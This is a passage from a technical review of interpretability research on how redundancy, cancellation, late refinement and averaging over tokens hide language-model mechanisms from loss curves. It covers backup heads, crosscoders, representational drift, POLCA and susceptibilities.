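Redundant heads can form during a sharp change in the loss without being visible in it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on a matching task. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters with their labels, then repeats one of the characters, and the model has to give its label. The labels are random in every sequence, so the model can't memorise them. It first learns to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50 per cent accuracy. The loss then drops suddenly, and accuracy reaches 99.99 per cent.

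Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads. Ablating the strongest, head 3, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and ablating any one of the others made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues then ablated every head in the layer except one. Head 3 alone reached about 98 per cent accuracy, roughly the same as all the others together. Some other heads also performed well alone. The previous-token heads in the first layer were redundant too, as each of three could support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

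The researchers also trained networks in which only one second-layer head was active from the start. These learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore speed up learning but are not needed for the final solution. Similarly, in the additive example with loss (a + b − 1)², both weights receive the same gradient, so their sum moves twice as fast as a single weight would. The difference between a and b never changes, so their starting values determine how much each contributes to the final sum.

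A loss curve from such a network shows when the ability appeared, but it would have the same shape for any division between a and b. Someone who grouped tokens by their loss curves would correctly find one shared event but could not tell how many heads took part. Singh and colleagues warn that ablating components one at a time can lead researchers to dismiss parts of a network that do perform the function.

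### Could a backup or an opposing pair form without moving the loss?

Minimizing the loss does not explain how a perfectly dormant backup forms. In the toy network with u = 1, the output is correct for any value of v, so the gradient on v is zero. Weight decay would shrink v and remove the backup, so something else must make v grow.

In the GPT-2 study, Wang and colleagues suggest that backups may form because of dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. To see how this could work in the toy network, suppose training switches off u and v independently, each one time in ten. With u = 1 and v = 0, the output fails whenever u is off, and the expected training loss is 0.05. With v = 1, it fails only when both are off, and the expected loss is 0.005. Training therefore favours the backup. But researchers evaluate checkpoints with dropout turned off, so the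 loss they measure stays at zero and the backup can form without changing any per-token loss curve.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They say this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout may still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2. They conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training and so creates a kind of natural dropout.

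A more ordinary explanation is that backup heads learn their skill on other text. Wang and colleagues point out that training is unlikely to favour modules that are redundant everywhere, but that redundancy on one narrow task is easier to explain. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers move names in some other contexts, and suggest that many heads perform a task if earlier heads have not already done it. A head that learned this way would visibly lower the loss on the text where it is active, while the loss on the John and Mary sentences could stay flat. Loss curves might therefore show the head forming, but not that it had become a backup. The idea has limits, since previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired in the same way, although Rushing and Nanda describe that evidence as anecdotal.

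In an opposing pair, one weight, p, raises a logit and another, n, lowers it. Their gradients are equal and opposite, so training on that logit alone keeps p + n constant, and the two cannot grow together unless other predictions drive them. Suppose p raises the logit of a repeated word in all contexts, while n lowers it only where repetition is less likely. If both grow from 0 to 2 in step, the logit stays at zero where both act and rises to 2 where only p acts, so the loss changes only on tokens where p acts alone.

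If the suppressor forms later than the copier, the otherwise flat loss curve should rise temporarily, because the model copies too confidently until the suppressor develops. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) is about a dip of this general kind, in which a model's performance falls below chance during training. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads emerge at similar points in training across models of different sizes, as name-mover heads do. This finding does not establish whether the loss changed at that time on the tokens where the two kinds of head cancel.

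McDougall and colleagues suggest three reasons why suppressors might form, and call all three speculative. Suppressors may reduce overconfidence, correct naive copying by earlier heads, or counteract a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use the same matrix to read and write tokens. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, but this could be a side effect of correcting copies. Weaker suppressors also appear in Pythia models that use separate matrices, so the third explanation cannot cover every case. The team proposes checking whether suppressors form at the same time as copying heads.

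*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) provides the one direct measurement of self-repair changing over time. It tracked head 9.9, one of the name movers, while fine-tuning a model on the John and Mary task. Self-repair of the head increased steadily and then shifted abruptly. The study suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads were responsible, but leaves this for further work. Fine-tuning on a single task changes the loss on that task, so the result does not show a backup forming at constant loss. To show that, researchers would have to ablate the primary heads and their backups together at successive checkpoints and record the intact model's loss on the same tokens.

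## Refinements late in training

Late in training, the model already predicts most of what it can, so a mechanism that improves its predictions further lowers the loss only slightly and can be hard to detect. Redundancy and cancellation instead hide a mechanism by offsetting its effect on the loss.

### How little loss is left

Equal improvements inside a network can lower the loss by very different amounts. Suppose a component raises the logit of the correct token while the other logits stay fixed. The token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability, rise by the same amount as its logit, but the loss falls much less if p was already high. The table gives the loss in nats (natural-log units).

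| Probability of the right token | Rise in logit | Fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.693 |
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.293 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.010 |
| 0.998 to 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.001 |

Raising the probability of the correct token from 10 to 20 per cent lowers the loss almost 70 times as much as raising it from 98 to 99 per cent, although the change in the logit is only slightly larger. At 98 per cent, even a perfect prediction would lower the token's loss by only 0.02 nats.

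Loss also saturates on uncertain tokens. Suppose a word follows some context 20 per cent of the time and the model gives it a probability of 22 per cent. Correcting the error lowers the average loss in that context by 0.0012 nats. When the word does come next, its loss is 0.095 nats higher than before, so the loss curve for that token rises as the model improves.

Such amounts are small compared with the noise. If the loss on a token varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, detecting a fall of 0.01 nats at two standard errors would take about 200 checkpoints before the change and 200 after, far more than the Pythia models have. Averaging over many tokens that share a mechanism helps, but only to the extent that their noise is independent.

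*Signal and Noise* (2025) estimates the noise in benchmark scores from the variation among a run's last few checkpoints, which takes little extra compute. This variation correlated closely with the variation between random initialisations, between data orders and between all the checkpoints of a run (R² of 0.82, 0.86 and 0.95, respectively). These correlations may not hold for the loss on single tokens.

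Some of the noise comes from the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Many developers now hold it constant for most of training and lower it only at the end, a schedule called warmup-stable-decay. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this schedule to test whether the final drop in learning rate reveals gains that a model made much earlier. It compares 135-million-parameter models trained with and without weight decay. With weight decay, each step stays larger relative to the weights, which should speed up learning and add noise.

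The run with weight decay finished with a higher loss than the other run when the learning-rate decay phase took up a tenth of training, but with a lower loss when that phase took up three tenths. According to the paper, the run had gained its advantage early, but noise had masked it. In the loss curve, the gain appeared to come at the end of training.

### Equal loss, different transfer

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied what happens when the loss can fall no further. They generated artificial text from known probabilistic models, including a random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest achievable loss. Their networks filled in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, but the loss was the same negative log-probability. Once a network gives every token its true probability, all its per-token losses are fixed. Yet the networks'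 accuracy on other tasks kept rising after the loss had converged.

Transfer was measured by training a linear classifier on a frozen network's internal representations. One task was to identify a hidden symbol in a sentence's parse tree. A network with 235 million parameters and ordinary training had a loss of 3.204 and reached 89.9 per cent accuracy. The same architecture, trained with an extra objective meant to spoil transfer, had a loss of 3.206 and reached 83.1 per cent. A classifier given the true probabilities, which correspond to the minimum loss of 3.196, reached only 71.2 per cent. So a low loss does not by itself produce representations that transfer well.

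The curvature of the loss, measured by the trace of the Hessian, did differ between the networks. On another parse-tree task, the trace was 8.0 for the ordinary network and 19.3 for the spoiled one, although both had a loss of 3.20. During ordinary training, the trace kept falling after the loss converged, while accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the grammar data and by 4.0 points on a second artificial dataset.

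Liu and colleagues prove one reason this happens. Text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model receives a non-zero gradient from each batch. At an exact minimum, the covariance of this gradient noise equals the Hessian, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Over roughly 1/η² steps at learning rate η, the noise moves the weights along the set of minima towards a smaller Hessian trace. If the toy network with output ab had noisy targets, the same effect would move it from (4, ¼) towards the balanced setting (1, 1).

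A smaller Hessian trace can accompany a better mechanism. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution for a one-layer transformer that fills in missing brackets is to count brackets, which their transfer task also requires. Solutions built from random features predict the missing bracket equally well, but many of their active neurons cancel one another, which raises the trace.

It is less clear that the LLC would reflect the change. The theorem about gradient noise assumes that the Hessian has the same rank, M, at every minimum. The exact LLC is then M/2 at all of them, so it cannot distinguish them any better than the loss can. The estimated LLC probably could, because with a stiff spring it is roughly proportional to the trace of the Hessian, which would make it about 2.4 times as high for the spoiled network. Liu and colleagues measured only the trace, and nobody seems to have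 computed LLCs or susceptibilities for networks like these. Liu and colleagues also relied on simple text, because they say that reaching the minimum loss on real text takes too much compute for now.

### Models that become easier to damage

On real text, longer training can make transfer worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 per cent lower on an instruction-following benchmark than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and its overall performance was about the same as that of a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. The team found no such reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up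 to 3 trillion tokens.

They looked for the cause by training smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the damage to the models' predictions increased steadily with the length of training.

Their analysis of a two-layer linear network suggests why late learning might matter so much here. The network learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the squared error by s². But if every weight then receives noise of variance v, the feature adds 2dvs to the error, where d is the width of the network. The net change in the error of the noisy network is

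s · (2dv − s).

Let 2dv = 0.5. A feature of strength 1 lowers the clean error by 1 and adds 0.5 to the damage from noise, so learning it is worthwhile with or without noise. A later feature of strength 0.1 lowers the clean error by only 0.01 and adds 0.05 to the damage. Compared with the stronger feature, its effect on the loss is a hundred times smaller, but its effect on sensitivity is only ten times smaller. If real networks behave similarly, a measure of sensitivity should detect late features better than the loss does.

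However, the cause may be the falling learning rate rather than the length of training, since in OLMo-1B the learning rate fell as the number of tokens grew. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured how weight noise affected the predictions of five public models. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, were trained on a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Their sensitivity to the noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

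The optimisation literature suggests an explanation. Gradient descent with steps of size η becomes unstable where the largest curvature exceeds 2/η, so the weights can settle into narrow valleys only when the steps are small. Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning-rate decay drives overtraining, although they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. In the small models that Springer and colleagues trained, every run ended at a learning rate of zero, so the final rate cannot explain why the longer runs were more fragile. But longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the decay and the extra training both remain possible causes.

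Pre-training loss can rank models differently from their performance after fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models with several learning rate schedules. The model trained at a constant rate had a final loss 0.127 nats higher than the best of the others, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points higher than any of them. At 1 billion parameters, its loss was 0.071 nats higher and its advantage after fine-tuning was only 0.3 points. The models trained without decay also ended in flatter regions of the loss.

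The LLC estimator does something close to adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the model degrades, particularly when a strong localization term keeps the SGLD samples near w₀. The estimated LLC should therefore rise during learning-rate decay, as should susceptibilities, which also depend on curvature. None of these teams tested either prediction. If the predictions hold, increases in these measures would be hard to interpret, because they would occur in many components at once as the weights settled into a narrower valley of the loss, whether or not the model had learned a new mechanism.

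### Following features with a crosscoder

Researchers use crosscoders to look for late changes in the activations instead of the loss. A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder, which approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints together, which avoids the problem of matching features between dictionaries trained separately on each checkpoint. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that separately trained dictionaries differ in part even when only the random seed changes.

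Every checkpoint t processes the same text and produces activations a_t(x). The crosscoder computes

f(x) = g( Σ_t E_t · a_t(x) + b )

â_t(x) = D_t · f(x) + b_t.

The encoders E_t feed into a single list of feature strengths f(x), and the function g sets weak ones to zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder D_t, which turns the shared list back into an approximation of that checkpoint's activations. Training minimises the approximation error plus a penalty that grows with f_i(x) · ‖D_t,i‖, where D_t,i is the vector for feature i at checkpoint t. If a checkpoint lacks the feature, the penalty drives the length of this vector towards zero. Plotting the length against t shows when the feature grew or faded, and the angle between vectors from different checkpoints shows whether it rotated, even if the feature does not affect any prediction.

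Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. Most features that were absent at the start began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, but they peaked at very different times. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the previous token arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000, long after the loss bump that accompanies the first induction heads. Features that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31 across 100 features).

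The same study examined sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb has to agree with a noun several words back. One feature marks phrases like "near the desk", and two others mark where such phrases end. Each of these three features was the largest contributor to the right answer at some point in training. The loss on the verb reflects only their combined effect, so it could not show which feature contributed most.

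Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, concentrated on features that matter for agreement. They estimated how much removing each feature would change the gap in log-probability between the right and the wrong verb, then compared checkpoints:

share at checkpoint 2 = |effect at 2| / ( |effect at 1| + |effect at 2| ).

Pythia-1B exceeded 90 per cent accuracy after 4 billion tokens and its accuracy stayed stable until 286 billion, but its important features kept changing. Across three compared checkpoints, a preposition detector had 99 per cent of its total effect at the last. The multilingual model BLOOM-1B used more of the same features for agreement in different languages after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, although its accuracy was similar.

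However, accuracy can stay flat while loss falls. If a model raises the probability of the correct verb from 60 to 95 per cent, its accuracy doesn't change, but its loss on that verb falls by 0.46 nats. Bayazit and colleagues did not compare their features with per-token loss curves, so some of these changes might have been visible in the loss. Nobody seems to have compared the features with susceptibilities either.

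Crosscoders can also miss or misrepresent late refinements. Replacing activations with the crosscoder's approximation usually raised the loss of Bayazit and colleagues' models by up to 0.2 nats. That is about twenty times the improvement from raising a token's predicted probability from 98 to 99 per cent, so the error could hide a small refinement. Because all checkpoints share the list f(x), each feature is also treated as responding to the same text throughout training. A detector that slowly widened from "woman" to all singular nouns for people might therefore show up as one feature fading and another growing. Ge and colleagues argue that such splitting wastes space in the dictionary, and they observed it only rarely.

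A crosscoder can also be fitted to weights. He and colleagues fitted one to the readout, the matrix that turns the final activations into logits. The logit of a token is h · w, where h is the final activation vector and w is the token's row in the readout, so between two checkpoints it changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

A loss curve mixes changes in a model's activations with changes in the readout that decodes them. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B completes "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", but the finished model's readout ranks "are" above "is" when applied to the same activations. The activations therefore contained the information before the model could express it. Pythia's readout reorganised most between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training, so this lag affects the dates assigned to early developments more than those assigned to late ones.

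### From induction heads to function-vector heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying. It measures in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that this measure had favoured the wrong heads, at least for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.

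The heads that matter most for such tasks compute a function vector, a compact encoding of the task. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples. To score a head, Yin and Steinhardt averaged its output over prompts for one task. They then inserted this average as they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

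In seven Pythia models followed across eight checkpoints, induction heads emerged at about step 1,000. Function-vector scores began to rise at about step 16,000 and kept rising until the end of training. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

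Because the two scores are correlated, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind of head while sparing the strongest heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy on few-example tasks about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads reduced it severely. The loss-based measure gave the reverse result in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference was smaller in larger models.

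Measuring loss on the answers to few-example tasks might have helped. That loss probably fell gradually from the time induction heads appeared, because accuracy on those tasks began to improve then and kept improving gradually. But a gradual fall would show no abrupt change at step 16,000, and clustering loss curves would not reveal that a second mechanism was taking over from the first.

Susceptibilities could contribute more here, because Yin and Steinhardt leave open what happens inside a changing head. It may replace induction with the better mechanism, or keep induction and add other functions, which would lower its induction score. If it replaces induction, its susceptibilities to repeated sequences should shrink towards those of an average head, but if it keeps induction, they should persist while new susceptibilities to the answers to few-example prompts develop. Nobody appears to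 have tried this. Wang and colleagues' embryology study used a model of only 3 million parameters, and Yin and Steinhardt found very low function-vector scores even at 70 million.

### Drift or refinement?

Much of this late change could be noise. The weights keep changing throughout training, so the parts of the network that carry out a function may keep changing without improving it. Neuroscientists observe something similar in animals, called representational drift, in which the neurons that carry a representation change over weeks while behaviour stays the same.

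Wilam's *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) tracked 169 elements of Python in OpenCoder-1.5B over 2 trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate. For each element, Wilam identified the 5 per cent of MLP neurons that responded most to it, called its carriers. For 16 of the elements, the grammar constrains the next token, as with the colon after "for x in y", so Wilam could also measure the loss on that token. The loss reached its lowest level within the first 4 per cent of training, but the carriers of all 169 elements were still changing at the end.

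Measurement error does not explain this. Wilam identified each element's carriers twice at one checkpoint, using independent sets of prompts. The two results overlapped by 84 per cent, so error alone would produce an apparent turnover of about 16 per cent. Near the end of training, turnover over 20,000 to 30,000 steps exceeded that error by 30 percentage points. In simulations, the method detected an abrupt settling in 99 per cent of cases.

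Much of the turnover looks like drift. Of the neurons that left a set of carriers, 57 per cent later returned, compared with 17 per cent of similar neurons outside the set. This suggests that the active neurons keep changing but come from a lasting pool of suitable ones. It is compatible with Ge and colleagues' finding that most features persist once formed, because a feature is a direction across many neurons. In OpenCoder, a linear classifier could still identify the Python elements from the activations almost perfectly.

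Besides the change in membership, the network appeared to rely more on the carriers as training went on. Wilam found that removing the current carriers raised the loss more than removing random neurons did, by 0.06 nats after 4 billion tokens, 0.25 after 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. Refinement would be expected to increase reliance in this way, but the uncertainty ranges for the last two figures overlap widely (0.03 to 0.66 and 0.10 to 0.70). The evidence for growth over the whole run is therefore stronger than the evidence for growth after the loss had levelled off.

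Change in a consistent direction is better evidence of refinement than change alone. Random drift should turn some function-vector heads back into induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw only the opposite change, from induction heads to function-vector heads, and they saw it in several models. The individual late features in Bayazit and colleagues' study are harder to classify as refinement or drift, because the study used only one training run per model family and another run might have developed different features.

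Drift and refinement can also be the same process. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, random gradient noise moves the weights while the loss stays at its minimum, but the average movement is towards flatter solutions. In their experiments, flatter solutions transferred better.

Lowering the learning rate could help separate the two, since smaller steps should slow random movement. In a branch of OpenCoder's training where the rate decayed, turnover slowed for all 169 elements, but the data mixture changed at the same moment, so Wilam could not attribute the slowing to the learning rate. The loss also fell clearly below its earlier floor in 7 of the 23 series that allowed a comparison, so in those series it could still improve after flattening at a constant learning rate.

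Susceptibilities would probably miss most of the turnover if each component were a whole MLP block. A block in OpenCoder has 6,144 neurons, and the ones that perform a given function can change while the block's overall relation to the loss stays much the same. Making every neuron a component would avoid this but require 147,456 separate sets of SGLD chains for each checkpoint.

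## Effects that disappear in averages over tokens

Averaging over tokens can hide a mechanism, much as treating a whole MLP block as one component hides its individual neurons. A mechanism can be hidden in the average over a whole corpus or a group of tokens, or in the loss on a single token when that loss depends on more than one mechanism.

### From the corpus to the single token

If a new mechanism lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on 1 per cent of tokens, the average loss falls by 0.005 nats. An improvement of 0.005 nats on every token would lower the average by the same amount.

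*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a task that combines 500 versions of the sparse parity problem. Each version has its own three relevant bits, and control bits indicate which version applies. The versions' frequencies follow a power law, and the hundredth most common makes up only about 0.05 per cent of the examples. When a network learns that version, its loss there drops from about 0.69, the value for a coin flip, to nearly zero, but the average loss falls by only 0.0004. The drops for different versions come at different times, so the average declines smoothly.

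Per-token curves avoid this dilution, but they are noisy, so researchers often average over a category or cluster of tokens. If the loss falls by 0.4 nats on half of these tokens and rises by 0.4 on the other half, the mean doesn't change. This cancellation is easy to detect, because the standard deviation of the changes is 0.4 nats and the individual curves fall into two groups. Clusters built from loss curves would not normally mix the two halves, so the risk is greater for categories that researchers define in advance, such as word endings or delimiters.

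Effects can also cancel on a single token, and no regrouping of loss curves will reveal them there. If one mechanism lowers the token's loss by 0.3 nats while another, perhaps a head that suppresses copying, raises it by 0.3, the token's curve stays flat. Either mechanism might still show up on other tokens that depend on it alone.

Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics to call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one learned unit and polygenic if it depends on several. They compared the loss on the same tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one size, but on most it fell at several, which suggests that most predictions are polygenic. They caution that learning may not come in discrete units, and that some of the abrupt drops could be noise because they had only one model of each size. Their curves are also evidence that the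 effects of different mechanisms add up on a token, but they don't establish how often those effects cancel.

### How POLCA divides a change in loss

Kangaslahti and colleagues designed Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA) for tokens that depend on several mechanisms. POLCA splits each change in a token's loss according to the directions in which the weights moved.

They choose the directions first. At regular intervals during training, they find the direction in weight space along which the average loss curves most sharply, excluding those already chosen. In their experiment on addition, they chose one every 200 steps, for a total of 50 directions in a space of about 9.5 million dimensions. They use high-curvature directions because earlier work found that most movement during training takes place in a small subspace of high curvature. Weights can also oscillate along such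 directions without the model learning anything, so the team drops every direction along which the average loss rises over the whole run.

Let b be one of these directions, written as a vector of length one, and let Δ be the movement of the weights between two checkpoints. The change in a token's loss ℓ that POLCA attributes to b is

(b · ∇ℓ) · (b · Δ) + ½ · μ_b · (b · Δ)²,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the token's loss at the earlier checkpoint and μ_b is the curvature of that loss along b. The first term is slope times distance, and the second corrects for curvature. Computing the curvature separately for every token would be too expensive. The team therefore takes the curvature of the average loss and scales it by how much the token's gradient along b changed, relative to the average gradient. In practice the correction matters little.

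For example, suppose two weights both increase by 0.1, and the token's loss has a slope of −3 in the first weight and +3 in the second. The two effects cancel, so the token's loss does not change. With each weight as its own direction, POLCA attributes a loss change of −0.3 to the first weight and +0.3 to the second.

The projected loss is the running total of these changes from the start of training, with one curve for each token and direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues group the curves for each direction separately, so a token can belong to one group for its carry and another for its digit position. They use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions of points and leaves outliers ungrouped.

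### Results on arithmetic and English

Adding random numbers produces a carry into the tens place 45 per cent of the time and into the hundreds place 49.5 per cent of the time. The purest cluster of loss curves had 51 per cent carries, so it was little better than a random selection of those digits.

The table compares this with other ways of tracking the tokens. Loss Change Allocation, the method that POLCA extends, attributes changes in loss to individual weights. Late breakthroughs are those after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

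| What the team clustered | Carries in the purest cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curves | 51.4% | 0% |
| Changes in loss between checkpoints | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss Change Allocation | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The purity comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because its figure is the best over 50 directions, while there is only one set of loss curves to cluster. But Loss Change Allocation also had 50 attempts, one for each of the 50 largest weights, and did much worse.

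The team dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve's change over the next 100 steps most exceeds its change over the previous 100. On a falling curve, the formula as written marks the end of a drop rather than its start, so some of the late breakthroughs may have begun before step 1,000. But this affects every row of the table, so it cannot easily explain the large gap between the last two.

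Fifty random directions capture on average only about five millionths of the squared movement of the weights, yet, surprisingly, one cluster still consisted of 90 per cent carries. This is probably because tokens with similar gradients have similar projected losses along almost any direction. Much of POLCA's success at grouping carries may therefore come from using gradients at all, while the high-curvature directions mainly help to find late breakthroughs.

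The team also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. Clustering the loss curves revealed one fairly simple skill, continuing nouns that span several tokens, and it revealed breakthroughs only very early in training. The POLCA clusters included "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and appositive phrases, which rename the noun before them.

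Along one direction, the projected loss moved in opposite ways on appositives and on similar phrases, such as items in a list. An average over both groups would have hidden only part of this movement, because the falls were generally larger than the rises.

The team dropped 4 of the 30 directions because the average loss rose along them. In 22 of the remaining 26, a few parts of speech could describe at least one cluster. There was no list of true skills to score these clusters against, as there was for carrying, so the English results are more suggestive than conclusive.

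### What POLCA can still miss

POLCA's result depends on the choice of directions. If the two diagonals replace the directions of the individual weights in the two-weight example, POLCA attributes no change in loss to either direction, and the opposing effects disappear again. The weights moved entirely along the diagonal on which both increase, where the token's loss has no slope. The loss is steep along the other diagonal, but the weights did not move along it.

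Kangaslahti and colleagues call the ideal choice of directions an open question and acknowledge that theirs could mix many concepts. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) gives some reason to expect mixing. It studied networks that grokked three tasks, under 15 combinations of model size and weight decay. Two to six principal components of the path through weight space were enough to rebuild a network with more than 95 per cent of the original accuracy on every task, and none of those components was specific to a single task. The evidence is indirect because POLCA uses directions of high curvature, but it shows that a small subspace can contain the learning without its axes matching the separate things the network learned.

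Filtering before clustering also removes information. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discard every token whose projected loss rises over training, which excluded an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens in the addition experiment and 6,656 of the 12,600 in English. In the two-weight example, this filter would keep the token for the direction that lowers its loss and discard it for the direction that raises it. Clustering could then reveal the improvement but not the mechanism that offset it. Each cluster also needs at least 150 tokens in the addition experiment and 300 in English, so the method misses rarer patterns.

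POLCA cannot reveal changes that happen while the network fits every token perfectly, because the gradients are then zero and there is no change in loss to divide. It also misses weight changes outside the chosen subspace. The largest model the team tried has 40 million parameters. For larger models, the method would probably need directions that take less compute to find. It would probably also have to use fewer checkpoints, which would make the curves harder to cluster.

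### The response that all heads share

Susceptibilities have a different averaging problem. Their first principal component, a response that all heads share, accounted for about 95 per cent of the variance in one layer of the model that Baker and colleagues studied and 99 per cent in the other. In the embryology study, Wang and colleagues combined the two layers and found that this component's share of the variance fell from 98.8 per cent at step 900 to 95.2 per cent at the end of training.

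Differences between heads can account for only the remaining variance. Even among induction tokens alone, the second component, which reflects the induction circuit, accounted for just 2.3 per cent of the variance at step 9,000 and 6.4 per cent at step 17,500, by which time the circuit had formed.

Baker and colleagues standardise each head's susceptibilities to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over all tokens. This puts the heads on the same scale but keeps their shared response. After the same step, Gordon and colleagues subtract each token's mean over the heads, which removes the shared response completely if every head has the same weight in it.

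In a model with four heads, subtracting each token's mean susceptibility over the heads turns (−3, −3, −3, −3) into (0, 0, 0, 0), the same result as for a token to which no head responds. A token with susceptibilities (−3, 0, 0, 0) becomes (−2.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) and remains distinct. The subtraction therefore makes mechanisms that belong to a few heads easier to find, but it removes the signal of any mechanism spread evenly over all of them.

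There is good reason to subtract the shared response. Otherwise, it would account for most of the distance between two tokens, and part of it may come from the estimator's correction term. But the shared response also reflects word boundaries, and Wang and colleagues count it among the most prominent structures in their model. They found the spacing fin in an analysis that kept the shared response, and they report that no small set of heads obviously encodes the fin.

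In the embryology study, Wang and colleagues also averaged over a category, in this case the susceptibilities of all spacing tokens. This average began to fall at about step 1,000, but it could not show that the category was splitting into ordinary spaces and spaces after long runs of other spaces. The team saw the split in plots of individual tokens, and then averaged separately by the number of preceding spaces.

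According to Gordon and colleagues, such an average is a good guide to a single mode, or pattern in the data, only when the tokens in the category are strongly associated with that mode and their associations with other modes are weak on average.

### One cluster per token, one number per head

According to the same theory, a token's susceptibility vector is a mixture,

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − χ̄.

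Here s_αβ(xy) measures how strongly a context pattern α and a continuation pattern β account for the token y after x. The vector χ_αβ is the heads' response to that pair, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average zero. The sum runs over every pair, but Gordon and colleagues' clustering assigns a token to at most one cluster.

A token's cluster can leave out part of how a model predicts that token. In a web page, predicting the "a" in the closing tag "</a>" depends on both the fact that a tag name comes next and the fact that the opening tag was an "a". The catalogue has a cluster for the contents of closing tags, which reflects only that a tag name comes next. If the model uses a separate mechanism to recall the opening tag, the token's membership in this cluster doesn't reveal that mechanism.

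Suppose one mechanism gives a token susceptibilities of (−2, 0) to two heads, and another gives (0, −2). A token that depends on both has (−2, −2), which is equally far from the tokens that depend only on the first and those that depend only on the second. It might join either cluster, or end up in the dense main body that the procedure discards. Subtracting the mean over the heads turns (−2, −2) into (0, 0), the same as for a token that depends on neither mechanism. This example is extreme because it has only two heads. With 16 heads, 14 of which do not respond, the mean is only −0.25, and the other two have values of −1.75 after the subtraction.

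Gordon and colleagues recognise this limitation when they compare their clusters with sparse autoencoders, in which several features are usually active on one token. A token that follows several overlapping patterns might match a feature for only one of them. They also suggest that larger models respond to more modes, which may blur the clusters and partly explain why they found fewer clusters in those models. They propose applying dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, to the susceptibility vectors. Each vector would then be a sum of several patterns and would not need a single label.

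Effects can also cancel within a single attention head. Earlier ablation work on the 3-million-parameter model classified two second-layer heads, 1:3 and 1:5, both as multigram heads and as heads that match brackets. If a head's two functions use separate weights and affect the average loss independently, its observable is the sum of two parts, and so is its susceptibility to each token. If one function contributes −1 for a token and the other contributes +1, the total is zero and the head appears irrelevant to that token.

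If the two jobs apply to different tokens, principal component analysis can partly separate them. Baker and colleagues' second component groups heads 1:3 and 1:5 with the heads outside the induction circuit, while their third groups them with heads that match brackets. But a model with 16 heads gives the analysis only 16 numbers per token, so a linear method can find at most 16 independent patterns of response, however many jobs the heads do. Treating parts of heads as separate components would raise that limit.

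### Clustering by gradients

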